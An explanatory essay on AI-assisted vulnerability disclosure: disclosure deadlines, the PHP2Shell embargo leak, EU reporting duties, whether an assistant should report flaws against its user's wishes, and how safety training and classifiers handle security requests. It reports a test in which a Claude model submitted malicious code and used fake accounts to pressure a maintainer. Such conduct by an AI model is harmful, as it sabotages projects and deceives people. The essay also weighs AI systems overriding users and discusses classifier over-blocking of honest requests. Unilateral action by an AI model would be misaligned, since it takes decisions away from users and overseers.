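Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, did the most to make 90 days the usual disclosure deadline after it started in 2014. In January 2015 it published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's scheduled patch, and Microsoft protested that Google had put its deadline ahead of customers. Google soon added a 14-day grace period for companies that had a patch scheduled. Since 2021, Project Zero has also waited 30 days after a patch before publishing technical details, if the patch arrives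 within the 90 days.

Supporters of a fixed disclosure deadline argue that people who run the software can't protect themselves from a flaw they have never heard of, and that an attacker may already know about it. They add that a company can postpone the repair for as long as it likes if it doesn't expect the flaw to be published. Opponents reply that publishing an unpatched flaw makes an attack likely, and that a rushed patch may be a bad one. They also point out that the same deadline can't suit both a browser with a paid security team and a library that two volunteers maintain.

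The risk of waiting to disclose a flaw depends largely on how likely an attacker is to find it independently in the meantime. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) estimated from a private collection of exploits that outsiders found about 6% of the underlying flaws within a year. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used public records for browsers and phones and estimated 15% to 20%. At either rate, most flaws would stay secret through a 90-day wait. But both studies predate capable AI auditors. The Linux kernel team now receives duplicate reports of flaws on the same day, which suggests that the rate is much higher for flaws that popular models can find.

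That is a reason for shorter deadlines, but maintainers also each receive more reports at once because of AI, so they may need longer ones.

A disclosure deadline normally gives the upstream maintainers of shared code time to write a patch, but a phone maker that uses the code may not hear about the flaw until that patch appears. In July 2025 Project Zero called this delay the "upstream patch gap" and began a trial to reduce it. Within a week of reporting a flaw, the team now announces which product is affected and when the 90-day deadline ends, without describing the flaw, so that downstream companies can prepare for an update. Attackers also learn where to look, and that hint is more useful to someone with a good AI auditor than it would have been ten years ago.

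### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise

Anthropic has changed its timetable for publishing flaws that its researchers find with Claude. For reports it sends from January 1, 2027, it will aim to publish critical and high-severity flaws after 30 days and all others after 45, or when a patch comes out if that is sooner. The target is seven days for flaws that attackers are already using. Earlier reports keep the old 90-day deadline.

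Maintainers who are making progress can ask for 14 more days, or seven if attacks have begun. Anthropic will generally accept the maintainer's severity rating, so a maintainer who rates a flaw medium instead of high gets 15 more days. If nobody replies within 15 days, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator, but the original deadline still applies. Once a patch exists, the company will usually wait 30 days before publishing full technical details, or longer if the software is unusually widespread or hard to update.

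Suppose Anthropic reports a critical flaw in the image library. If the maintainers release a patch on day 20, Anthropic publishes the full details around day 50. If they are still working on a patch on day 30, they can ask for an extension to day 44. If they never reply, Anthropic can publish on day 30 even if no patch exists.

Garrity complained in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that the earlier version of the policy contradicted itself, because one clause had Anthropic publishing details when a patch appeared and another had it waiting 45 days. The new version has the same structure, but with a 30-day wait. The clauses are compatible if the first refers to a brief warning and the second to an explanation of how the flaw works, but Anthropic hasn't defined how much detail the warning would contain. The amount of detail matters a good deal when attackers can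 read a library's source code.

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no disclosure deadline. Reports are private by default, and OpenAI usually publishes them only with the maintainer's consent. It reserves the right to publish without consent in several situations, such as when attackers are using the flaw, when the maintainer can't be reached or hasn't acted with reasonable diligence, or when publication is essential to protect OpenAI, its users or the public. It may also report the flaw to government agencies and national response teams.

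| | Anthropic, reports from January 2027 | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 30 days for critical and high, 45 for others | None |
| Flaw under attack | 7 days | May publish without consent |
| No reply | Outside coordinator after 15 days, then publication | May publish or inform authorities |
| Review before sending | Generally a human researcher | A security engineer |
| Volume | Seeks to agree a pace before sending large batches | No limit stated |
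| After a patch | Usually 30 days before full details | No set wait |

OpenAI says in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) that it expects its models to find more bugs, and more complicated ones, which may take longer to fix properly. Anthropic gives no reason in its policy for moving the other way. The most likely reason is that other people's models will find the same flaws sooner.

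Both predictions can be right, but a deadline with extensions seems better for the image library. Phone owners take no part in a private arrangement between an AI company and a maintainer, and a deadline gives them some assurance that the arrangement will end. Under OpenAI's policy, they depend on the company's judgment of what counts as reasonable diligence. OpenAI also checks whether it uses the affected code and alerts its own teams if it does. This is sensible, but it lets OpenAI start protecting itself before most other users of the library can.

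Each policy applies only to flaws that the company itself discovers, so neither covers the developer in the example. The policies set no deadline for a customer who finds a flaw with Claude or Codex, and they don't require anyone to check the customer's report before it goes out.

### More reports than repairs

On its dashboard, Anthropic uses "disclosed" to mean that it has told the maintainers, not the public.

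| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6.1% | 12.4% |
| Reported, no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws that were patched doubled, while the number without a known patch roughly tripled. Over those 164 days, the totals grew by about 21 reports and three patches a day. If Anthropic sent no more reports and maintainers kept patching at that rate, they would need almost four years to patch the rest.

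That projection is too pessimistic, because the patched share probably understates how much maintainers have done. Recent reports and unannounced patches both lower that share. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) also counts a flaw as patched only if the repair landed after the report. Garrity found several cases where the repair apparently came first, perhaps because someone else had reported the same flaw.

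Some reports will never lead to a patch. Some of these are false alarms, and others describe real flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because attackers can't normally reach the affected code. The outside firms that check findings still count these flaws as real.

The comparison between May and November is shaky too. Anthropic discovered that many of its reported findings duplicated others it had made, and it removed them from the November totals. If the May figures contained duplicates as well, part of the improvement comes from the recount. Maintainers also had to read each duplicate that Anthropic reported.

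A larger group of flaws hasn't reached maintainers. By November, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but Anthropic had passed on only 1,862 through that route. Some of the others may be duplicates or may have gone out directly, but Anthropic acknowledges holding back many confirmed bugs because it lacks the capacity to report them. Garrity, whose employer VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, estimated in the dashboard's first month that Anthropic would need 2.4 years to work through its candidates at its pace then. He expected other researchers to find many of the same flaws in the meantime, and worried that attackers would too.

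For each flaw it has found but not yet disclosed, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short string of characters computed from the finding's full description. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic releases the description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed. This can show that Anthropic knew of a flaw in the image library by a certain date, but it doesn't help the library's users until the description is released.

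Anthropic calls the gap between finding flaws and fixing them "a major challenge for cybersecurity" in Help Net Security's *Anthropic*. Its promise to agree on a pace is a fair response to the maintainers who asked it to slow down, but part of the delay now comes before the report, when no disclosure deadline applies. For example, a maintainer who accepts five reports a month gets 30 or 45 days for each, but Anthropic holds the sixth flaw without reporting it.

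Between July 1 and mid-October 2026, PHP's security team published 15 vulnerabilities and closed 106 reports that were duplicates, didn't reproduce or didn't describe a vulnerability. Daubois says that a backlog remains. The team accepts AI-written reports as long as the sender has reproduced the problem and understands it. According to Daubois, ruling out a crash that doesn't reproduce takes as long as confirming a real bug.

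The team has responded partly with more AI, using OpenAI's Daybreak Red to test claims and group reports that share a cause, though a person decides every case. It has also needed more people. *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team* (Barron, 2026) describes an "influx" of reports and proposed changes, and announces a short-term hire to work on bugs that aren't vulnerabilities. Most projects have no foundation to pay for such a hire. The PHP Foundation advises maintainers that they "do not owe anyone heroics", which is fair to volunteers but does little to reassure people whose phones contain their libraries.

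### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is the clearest recent case of an audit of shared code, because the auditors, their sponsor, the maintainers and the people at risk were all different groups. According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the security firm Quarkslab audited PHP in 2024 with funding from Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency. While fixing one of the problems Quarkslab reported, a PHP developer noticed signs of a deeper one. Someone sketched a possible attack, but nobody found a way to carry it out.

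The security team drafted several repairs, but each could have broken existing websites, created a new weakness or forced many PHP extension authors to change their code. The team decided by consensus and couldn't agree, so the work stopped and restarted for months. The Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" and blames the decision process and a lack of resources.

Calif began its audit on July 30, 2026. On August 11 one of its researchers reported that an attacker with no password could use the flaw to run commands on a server. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day, and Wiz reported further ways to attack it on August 24. Constantin relays OpenAI's view that AI found the flaws before attackers did. The known dates fit that view, but attackers could have used the flaws earlier without disclosing it.

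The repair became the Foundation's top priority, and people eventually worked on it through weekends and around the clock. They planned to publish on October 22 and kept the secret for ten weeks.

News of the flaws leaked on October 20 through several people. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) traces the leak to an anonymous post on the forum Hacker News, which disappeared after screenshots had spread. The security company watchTowr then publicly confirmed that the flaws were real and posted both CVE numbers, while acknowledging that "we were all supposed to wait". In Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*, a forum user says they hadn't known about any restriction.

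The CVE numbers alone revealed no technical details. But at about 20:00 UTC that evening, Calif published a video of its proof of concept working against real targets, according to Constantin (2026) in *A structural failure*. Calif had posted it by mistake and took it down, but copies had already spread. Chainguard, a company that supplies secured versions of open-source software, also shipped the fixes before the embargo ended. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, argued that reports of attacks justified the early release. ericlbarnes (2026) replies in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that the reports don't hold up.

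The Foundation moved the release forward by one day, to October 21. It didn't publish immediately because the groups that package PHP for different operating systems weren't ready, so many users would have known about the flaws without an easy way to update.

In the meantime, people acted on rumours. Posts gave the severity as 10.0 out of 10, but the official score was 9.2. That error did little harm, but the most often repeated protective measure applied to only one of the two flaws. Daubois found no write-up that mentioned the measure PHP's advisory put first for the other flaw. An embargo exists partly so that the warning and the correct instructions arrive together, and here the warning came a day early.

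Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on October 21. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update and how to check that it had installed. Some had no official update available, because PHP patched only its four most recent release lines and many servers run older ones.

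Attackers may not have needed the leak. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to October 17, three days before the forum post, and the start of mass activity to shortly after the patches came out. Amazon recorded one of the early attempts. Those attackers may have found the flaws themselves or heard about them from someone under the embargo. The early attempts give Lorenc's argument some support, but they are weaker evidence than successful attacks would be, and Chainguard's early release helped its own customers while everyone else was still waiting.

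The extent of the damage is also disputed. On October 30, Whittaker (2026) judged in *PHP had a rough week for security* that the world had largely averted a wave of mass hacks. Five days later, the headline of Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, described a new chained exploit that "ravages servers". In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. A low number of attacks wouldn't settle that question, because taking sites offline and patching quickly may have prevented more.

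Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix* that the Foundation disclosed a third flaw within days, but left its fix to a routine release because an attack needed "a very unlikely combination" of settings. In November, PHP patched seven more critical flaws. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that one of them resulted from an incomplete October fix.

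Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, calls the process a model in some ways until it broke down at the end. That seems right, since the findings went privately to the people who could repair them, and the breaches came late, from people and companies that had learned of the flaws or the date. Checks on who may use an AI model would have done little to prevent these breaches. Calif, for example, was a legitimate auditor that had reported its finding properly, and its video still became public.

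The case also offers some evidence for both sides of the deadline dispute. PHP's developers left the problem unrepaired for about two years when no outsider was waiting for a fix, then repaired it 71 days after Calif's report. The reports brought proof of a working attack as well as outside pressure, so a deadline alone might not have had the same effect. But the repair took much longer than the 30 days that Anthropic's 2027 timetable normally allows. If Anthropic had reported the flaw on August 11 under that timetable, the normal deadline would have been September 10 and the extended one September 24. The developers opened their proposed fix for review on September 25, and it eventually changed 390 files. Anthropic allows itself to adjust deadlines for exceptionally complex repairs, and it would have had to do so for a flaw like this one.

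### What manufacturers must report in the European Union

The timetables above are voluntary. In the European Union, the Cyber Resilience Act has imposed a separate legal duty since September 11, 2026. It falls on manufacturers, meaning those who sell hardware or software under their own name, and it covers any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. The manufacturer must:

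- send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation;
- send a fuller notification within 72 hours, describing the product, the general nature of the problem and any available protection;
- send a final report within 14 days of having a fix or another remedy.

Manufacturers send these reports through one platform to the national computer security response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They must also inform affected users. Similar rules apply to severe security incidents, for which the final report is due within a month. The duty covers products already on sale before the Act.

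A phone maker that ships the image library would have to report attacks on its phones even though volunteers wrote the faulty code. The Act requires a flaw to be reported only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it on somebody's system without permission. An unexploited flaw that an assistant finds during an audit doesn't have to be reported, and neither does a researcher's authorized test. The attempts against PHP on October 17 wouldn't necessarily have started the 24-hour reporting period.

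In a 2023 open letter, dozens of security specialists warned that an earlier draft would give governments a list of unpatched flaws, which spies could steal or the governments could use themselves. The final text lets a national team delay passing on a notification in exceptional cases, and it doesn't require manufacturers to hand over an exploit. These changes reduce the danger, but attackers would still want a day-old warning about an unpatched flaw in a popular phone.

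Another duty in the Act is more directly relevant to audits. From December 11, 2027, a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component of its product, including an open-source one, will have to report it to whoever maintains that component. If the manufacturer has written a fix, it will also have to share the relevant code where appropriate. A company that sells a product in the EU containing a fork of the image library would then break the law if it repaired an inherited flaw in its own copy without reporting it.

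## Who should tell the maintainers

The European duty falls on manufacturers, not on AI assistants. If the assistant finds a serious flaw today in code that the company's fork inherited from the image library, the developer will know about it but the maintainers won't.

The assistant could only answer the developer. It could also tell the developer that other products share the code, and offer to help write a private report to the maintainers. Alternatively, the assistant or the AI company that runs it could inform the maintainers even if the developer objects.

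The assistant owes the developer an accurate answer and some discretion about the company's code. What it owes the maintainers and the owners of the phones is less clear, because they never asked it for anything. Maintainers want reports that are true, private and easy to reproduce, and an overworked maintainer may prefer no report to a false one. The phone owners need a fix, though most of them have never heard of the library.

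### Answering only the developer

An assistant that only answers the developer's questions treats the developer as a client who can decide whom to tell. Hired auditors often work this way, and it is the right approach for the payroll program, which has no outside users to warn. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also gives this approach some support, because it allows a model to pursue only goals that follow from its instructions and the Spec.

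But with the image library, this approach gives the developer a worse answer. The company forked the library five years ago, so the maintainers may have since fixed the flaw, and the developer may only need to copy their patch. If they haven't, a private fix is one more change the company must preserve whenever it merges official updates. And if the fork is public, the fix could reveal the flaw. A competent auditor would mention all of this without being asked.

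The Spec doesn't require silence either. OpenAI asks models to consider what third parties would plausibly want when interpreting an instruction, and compares the assistant to a conscientious employee who sometimes pushes back. According to Newsroom America, the October 2026 version adds that acting with care includes following relevant professional norms. Security researchers have treated private reporting as a norm for decades, so an assistant that brings it up is staying within its role.

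### Offering to help with a report

The assistant could tell the developer that the faulty function also appears in a public library, suggest checking the latest official version, and offer to draft a private report. It could advise the company to repair its own web servers immediately but to keep the change out of any public repository until the maintainers have a patch. This takes only a few sentences and reveals little, because someone who copied the library to break into phones already knows that phones use it.

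The main risk is that the report is wrong. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* says that when Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, tested Claude Mythos Preview on its own systems and several open-source projects, it found many false positives that people had to review. The problem was worst in C and C++ code, where the model often flagged speculative issues. Image libraries are commonly written in those languages. An assistant can also make a false finding look more credible by writing it up well.

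The developer can catch some of these mistakes by running the code and checking whether a stranger's image could reach the faulty function. PHP's security team expects this of people who send it AI-written reports. But a developer with an ordinary account may not get an image that triggers the crash from the assistant, because the AI companies reserve much of that work for approved users. The developer then has to make one without help or send the maintainers less evidence than they want. In either case, the draft should separate what the developer has reproduced from the model's unconfirmed findings.

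The developer may also do nothing with the draft. Withholding the patch until the developer promises to report the flaw would leave the company's own customers exposed, and the assistant couldn't check the promise. Once a model has raised a concern, OpenAI tells it to respect the user's final decision. That seems right for most developers. Many people who fail to report a flaw have probably never considered who else runs the code, and a clear explanation and a finished draft remove much of the work of reporting it.

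### When a contract requires secrecy

Drafting a report for the maintainers does not help a user who has agreed not to send one. Some of the first organisations to use Anthropic's Mythos model were in this position. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 large companies and operators of critical infrastructure access to the model for defensive work. The partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan, at first had to keep their findings inside the programme. Anthropic's own tests had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, so the partners could expect to find flaws that affected far more people than their own customers.

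The partners themselves had asked for the secrecy. According to Quartz, they worried about exposing sensitive findings and feared that attackers would target them if their involvement became known. These are good reasons to keep quiet about a bank's internal systems, but weaker ones for a flaw in a shared library, because the bank can describe the flaw to the maintainers without revealing anything about its own network.

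Critics argued that the rule left smaller organisations exposed, and in May Anthropic changed it. Partners may now share findings with security teams at other companies, industry bodies, government agencies, open-source maintainers, journalists and the public. They must still follow responsible disclosure norms. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* describes these as allowing reasonable time for patches and limiting details that would help an attacker.

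Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks. He also encouraged Anthropic's competitors to take a similar approach. Anthropic had begun telling partners about the new terms the week before, so his letter probably didn't cause the change.

The revised rule lets partners warn others but doesn't require them to; Quartz reports that they share at their own discretion. Under the old terms, a partner that found a flaw in the image library had to stay silent. Now it may tell the maintainers, only a few favoured business partners, or nobody.

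The Next Web notes that the change does not resolve the complaint that 40 to 50 organisations see what Mythos finds before everyone else does. When code is shared, who is protected depends largely on whom the partner tells. American banks in the programme have passed findings on to smaller banks that lack access, which protects those banks. But a report to the maintainers of an image library can lead to a patch for everyone who uses it, including organisations that no partner has dealt with.

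The developer in the example could have a similar problem on a smaller scale if they are a contractor who signed an agreement covering everything the audit finds, including flaws in code the client didn't write. The assistant probably can't see that agreement, but it can point out that the flaw is in public code, which is a good argument for the contractor to use when asking the client for permission to report it.

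### If the developer refuses

Suppose the developer is free to report the flaw but decides not to, perhaps because the company is about to launch a product and wants to avoid awkward questions. The argument for the AI reporting it anyway is that the flaw endangers people who have no say in the decision. A report would also do the company very little harm, because the faulty code is already public and a message to the maintainers needn't name the company.

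This argument is stronger here than for most confidential information. A doctor who reveals a diagnosis exposes something about the patient, but a report on the image library might reveal nothing about the developer except that somebody audited the code. But if the flaw appears only where the company's camera code interacts with the inherited code, an accurate report might have to describe private work. The maintainers might also guess who sent the report if few companies use that part of the library.

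Silence does little harm if another user will soon report the same flaw, so the argument for overriding the developer is strongest for flaws that few models can find. But overriding the developer looks worse as a general policy than for a single flaw. Suppose 200 people ask assistants to audit the image library in one month. Each audit produces three findings that look serious, and one in four is real, which is close to the share that survived Echo's checks. If the assistants reported everything automatically, the maintainers would get 600 messages, of which 450 would be false and most of the other 150 would describe the same few flaws. Even a maintainer who wanted every true report would struggle to pick them out. The numbers are invented, but any popular library would have this problem.

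Developers might also change their behaviour if they expected an assistant to write to outsiders without their consent. Some would remove the licence headers before submitting the code. Others would switch to an open-weight model on their own computers, or skip the audit. The assistant would then lose its chance to persuade them to send a report voluntarily. Nobody knows how many people would react this way, but companies care a great deal about who sees their source code.

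### What the companies tell their models

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec forbids models from acting as enforcers of law or morality, and gives whistleblowing as an example. This is a root-level rule, so neither users nor application developers can override it.

OpenAI also tells models to "never take actions to directly try to benefit humanity unless explicitly instructed". This rule would cover an unrequested bug report, which arguably isn't whistleblowing because it accuses nobody. In the Spec's example, a user is having trouble with a colleague. The model may suggest ways to approach the colleague, but it must not message the colleague on its own. Contacting the maintainers is a close parallel. The Spec also lists sending email among the side effects that a model should minimise. A model that thinks it needs to go beyond its agreed task must ask the user first, even if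 the extra step would be in the user's interest.

The October 2026 revision changed part of this. Mowshowitz, who compared the two versions, reports that OpenAI moved the principle on controlling side effects from the root level to the user level, where a user can explicitly override it. This makes it more plausible that a developer could tell an agent to email reports without asking each time, which would be convenient for the developer but possibly bad for maintainers. The change wouldn't let the agent send a report that the developer had forbidden. Under the new version, models also must not get around a prohibition by delegating or acting indirectly, so the agent couldn't have a second agent write to the maintainers. Mowshowitz considers the two versions similar overall.

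Anthropic reaches nearly the same result in Claude's constitution, but presents it as temporary. In the version published in January 2026, the company accepts that a model might in principle be justified in reporting severe human misconduct to outsiders after exhausting other options. For now, it wants Claude to rule this out unless someone with the authority to approve it has done so. Its reasons are that Claude's judgment isn't yet good enough, that mistakes could be serious, and that society has no arrangements for handling such reports. Claude may still raise concerns with the user, propose alternatives or decline to continue. An unreported flaw in a library is usually less serious than severe misconduct, so it would be odd to allow an AI more independence in reporting one.

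The UK AI Security Institute reported in October that, during a July 2026 test, a Claude model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The model was not trying to report a flaw, but the case is a good reason not to let models contact maintainers unsupervised.

Even an honest model could send a report to the wrong person. Many projects include a file that gives an address for security reports, and anyone who controls a fork can change the address in their copy. A model that relied on the file could send details of an unpatched flaw to an attacker. OpenAI tells models to treat instructions in attached files as information with no authority by default, and to check with the user before following any that could have serious side effects. Either a person or a careful model could look up the address on the project's official website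 before sending anything, but a person is also accountable for the decision.

### What the AI company could do

Many of these objections apply less to the company than to its model. A company's staff could remove duplicates, test a finding and confirm the maintainers' address. OpenAI already treats reporting by the model and by the company differently for other dangers. Its models must not report users on their own, but the company monitors for misuse. After human review, it may refer a case to the police if the case involves an imminent threat of serious physical harm or another severe risk to public safety. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counts two police referrals by Anthropic within six weeks and complains that Anthropic has published no threshold for making them.

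An unexploited flaw in an image library would rarely count as an imminent threat, and the police couldn't fix it. The companies' rules on coordinated disclosure would be a more natural place to cover customers' findings, but they don't currently commit either company to reporting a flaw found in a customer's session.

There are good reasons to hesitate before adding such a commitment. Customers in Anthropic's verified access programme let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, and they might reasonably want a separate choice about whether it also uses the data to report bugs. The commitment would not cover customers who are exempt from retention. Anthropic also lacks the capacity to report all the confirmed flaws it already knows about, so a customer's finding might wait for months.

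A company might still be justified in overriding a customer in an emergency, for example if the session shows that attackers are already using the flaw and the customer refuses to warn anyone. The danger to phone owners is then real, and a short private message to the maintainers would do the customer little harm. If the customer intends to sell the flaw to attackers, their claim to confidentiality is even weaker. A human should decide such cases, because an assistant that sees only one conversation can easily misjudge both the attack and the customer.

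Anthropic can protect phone owners from ordinary flaws in public code without using the developer's conversation. Its researchers already audit open-source projects without asking permission, so they may find the same flaw in the official image library and report it as their own discovery. The developer's session stays private as long as it didn't prompt them to choose that library. The researchers may take longer than the developer did to find the flaw, or miss it.

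## How models and classifiers are trained for security requests

Once an AI company decides what its assistant should do for the developer, it has to train a model to do it without a person reading each message. OpenAI and Anthropic do this in broadly the same way. They write a policy, train the model to follow it, and run separate safety classifiers to catch what the training missed.

### From a written policy to a trained model

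Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) outlines the company's process. A safeguards team writes the usage policy, and outside experts look for its weak points by giving the model difficult requests and studying the answers. The team also works with the staff who train the model, and if tests turn up harmful answers, they can adjust the reward models, which score answers during training, or the standing instructions that a released model receives. Before a release, Claude models grade the new model's answers and people check the grades. The post's fullest examples concern elections and self-harm, so it gives little idea of what a graded answer to a code audit would look like.

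OpenAI has published more detail. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the training of GPT-5, which went roughly like this:

1. OpenAI divides safety-related requests into categories and writes a specification for each one, setting out what makes an answer safe or unsafe. Cybersecurity falls under "illicit wrongdoing".
2. A reasoning model receives a request together with the specification and an instruction to consult it. It writes out its reasoning and then an answer.
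3. A second model, which also has the specification, acts as a judge and throws out the examples with unsafe answers.
4. The model in training learns from the remaining examples, but without the specification attached. It has to learn to recall the policy, because a real user's message won't include it.
5. The model then writes its own answers to further requests. Reward models score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

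OpenAI had used most of these steps before. The new part was what the reward models scored.

### Safe completions

OpenAI trained its earlier models to sort requests into ones to answer and ones to refuse. This worked for openly malicious requests but was less reliable for the rest. Yuan and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 two requests for the same information about fireworks. It answered one in full and refused the one that sounded more sinister.

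That kind of training works badly for the developer's message. If the model classifies the request as an honest audit, it may give the developer everything, including an exploit, but otherwise it won't even provide a patch.

OpenAI calls its replacement "safe completions". The model learns to choose between answering directly, giving only the part that the policy allows, and declining with a reason and some alternatives. During the final stage of training, each answer gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is *h* × *s*. A serious policy violation scores 0 for safety, and a borderline one scores between 0 and 1. An answer can score as helpful by doing what the user asked or by offering something else that serves the user's goal.

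With invented scores, possible answers to the developer might compare as follows.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General advice on testing the library | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| A finding and a patch | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| The same, with an image that crashes the library | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| The same, with a working exploit | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

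The response that gives the finding and the patch scores highest. OpenAI's choice to multiply the scores matters because adding them would give the exploit 1.0 and the flat refusal 1.1, almost the same total.

The table also depends on the safety scores, which come from the specification. OpenAI's test for wrongdoing is whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. The formula doesn't distinguish the image library from a payroll program on one server. If OpenAI wants its models to be more careful with code that runs on other people's phones, it has to write that into the specification. Intent still matters too, since a user who states a clear wish to do harm should get a refusal even when the policy would otherwise allow the information.

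To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model resembling OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differed in many other ways. The prompts were about 9,000 safety-related requests from real ChatGPT use. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers to dual-use prompts 9 percentage points more often than o3. In the matched pair, the version with the new training also did better on those prompts, so the new training probably explains some of GPT-5 Thinking's improvement.

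People who had not seen OpenAI's policy then compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. For the matched pair of models, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They judged the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%, and rated the rest as ties.

These are good results, but an honest developer might notice less of a change than they suggest. By the automated grades, the matched pair's largest gain in helpfulness was on malicious prompts, where the new model gave safety advice and alternatives instead of a flat refusal. The gain on dual-use prompts was small. The new model also did slightly worse on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, the category that includes hacking, although Yuan and colleagues think those failures were milder. They studied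 biology requests separately but grouped cybersecurity with other wrongdoing.

OpenAI's newer models seem to have kept improving in the same direction. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's summary of the model's system card (the safety report published with a release), reports that Astra does better than GPT-5.6 Sol at both completing unsafe requests safely and not refusing harmless ones. The comparison covers many kinds of difficult requests, so it can't show how much better Astra handles an audit.

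OpenAI has also gone back to strengthening refusals for cybersecurity. Its *Path to Astra* lists training the model "to more reliably refuse harmful cyber requests" among the new protections. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that, at launch, ordinary users could get defensive help such as secure code review, while OpenAI blocked exploit creation.

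Some later research deliberately combines the two approaches. *ALTSTEER* (2026) doesn't change which requests are refused, but gives the user an explanation and a constructive alternative with each refusal. That seems right when the user asks for an exploit, but when the user asks the model to find flaws, a better-written refusal would still leave the flaw in the library.

### Classifiers and the safety margin

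Training makes a model likely to follow the policy but can't guarantee it, and some users will try to trick the model. The potential harm has also grown as models have become better at hacking. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that the company's models went from scoring 27% on hacking contests in August 2025 to 76% in November. OpenAI therefore also monitors what its models do. It may block an answer, send the request to a less capable model, or refer the account to staff who can take action against the user.

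Anthropic's classifiers are versions of Claude, each instructed or trained to spot one kind of violation. According to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, Anthropic trained those for Claude Fable 5 on harmful cybersecurity exchanges and on attacks that its automated testers generated. They work in two stages. The first checks for signs of misuse in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A classifier then makes the final decision about any traffic the first stage flags. This presumably saves money, since only flagged traffic needs the second stage.

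When the classifiers block a cybersecurity request to Fable, the older model Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead and the user sees a notice. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* argues that this is far better than an outright refusal. It is, but the developer may get a less thorough audit than they expected. Opus also answers the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back to Fable.

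Anthropic deliberately sets a classifier's blocking threshold so that it also blocks many requests that are probably harmless, which the company calls the safety margin. The margin catches harmful requests that look innocent. It also means that someone who gets slightly past the threshold should reach only material that is not very dangerous. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

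A classifier's safety margin blocks some honest users' requests, and these make up a larger share of all blocked requests when harmful requests are rare. As an invented example, suppose that out of 100,000 requests for help with code security, 100 are harmful.

| | Narrow margin | Wide margin |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked, out of 100 | 80 | 99 |
| Honest requests blocked, out of 99,900 | 999 | 9,990 |
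| Honest requests blocked for each harmful one | About 12 | About 101 |

The narrow margin blocks only 1% of honest requests, but that is still 12 honest requests for every harmful one it blocks. The wide margin blocks 19 more harmful requests and 8,991 more honest ones, or about 473 honest requests for each additional harmful one. If only ten of the 100,000 requests were harmful, the wide margin would block about 1,010 honest requests for each harmful one, even though the classifier's accuracy had not changed.

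That could still be worth it. One of those 19 requests might lead to an attack on millions of phones, while a blocked honest user still gets an answer from Opus 4.8 and loses only what Fable would have done better. But the attacker gets an answer from Opus too, so the margin protects the phones only from what Fable can do and Opus can't.

When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic reported that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure can't go into the table, because it counts sessions instead of requests and includes people who used Fable for unrelated work such as spreadsheets. People who work in security should expect the safeguards to trigger much more often. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, which covers the current Fable 5.2, tells users to expect "high fallback rates" on routine cybersecurity tasks.

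According to the same help page, Anthropic charges users for some requests that it blocks before the model answers, but only in the categories where its classifiers have the fewest false positives. These categories include biology but not cybersecurity.

### The withdrawal and return of Fable 5

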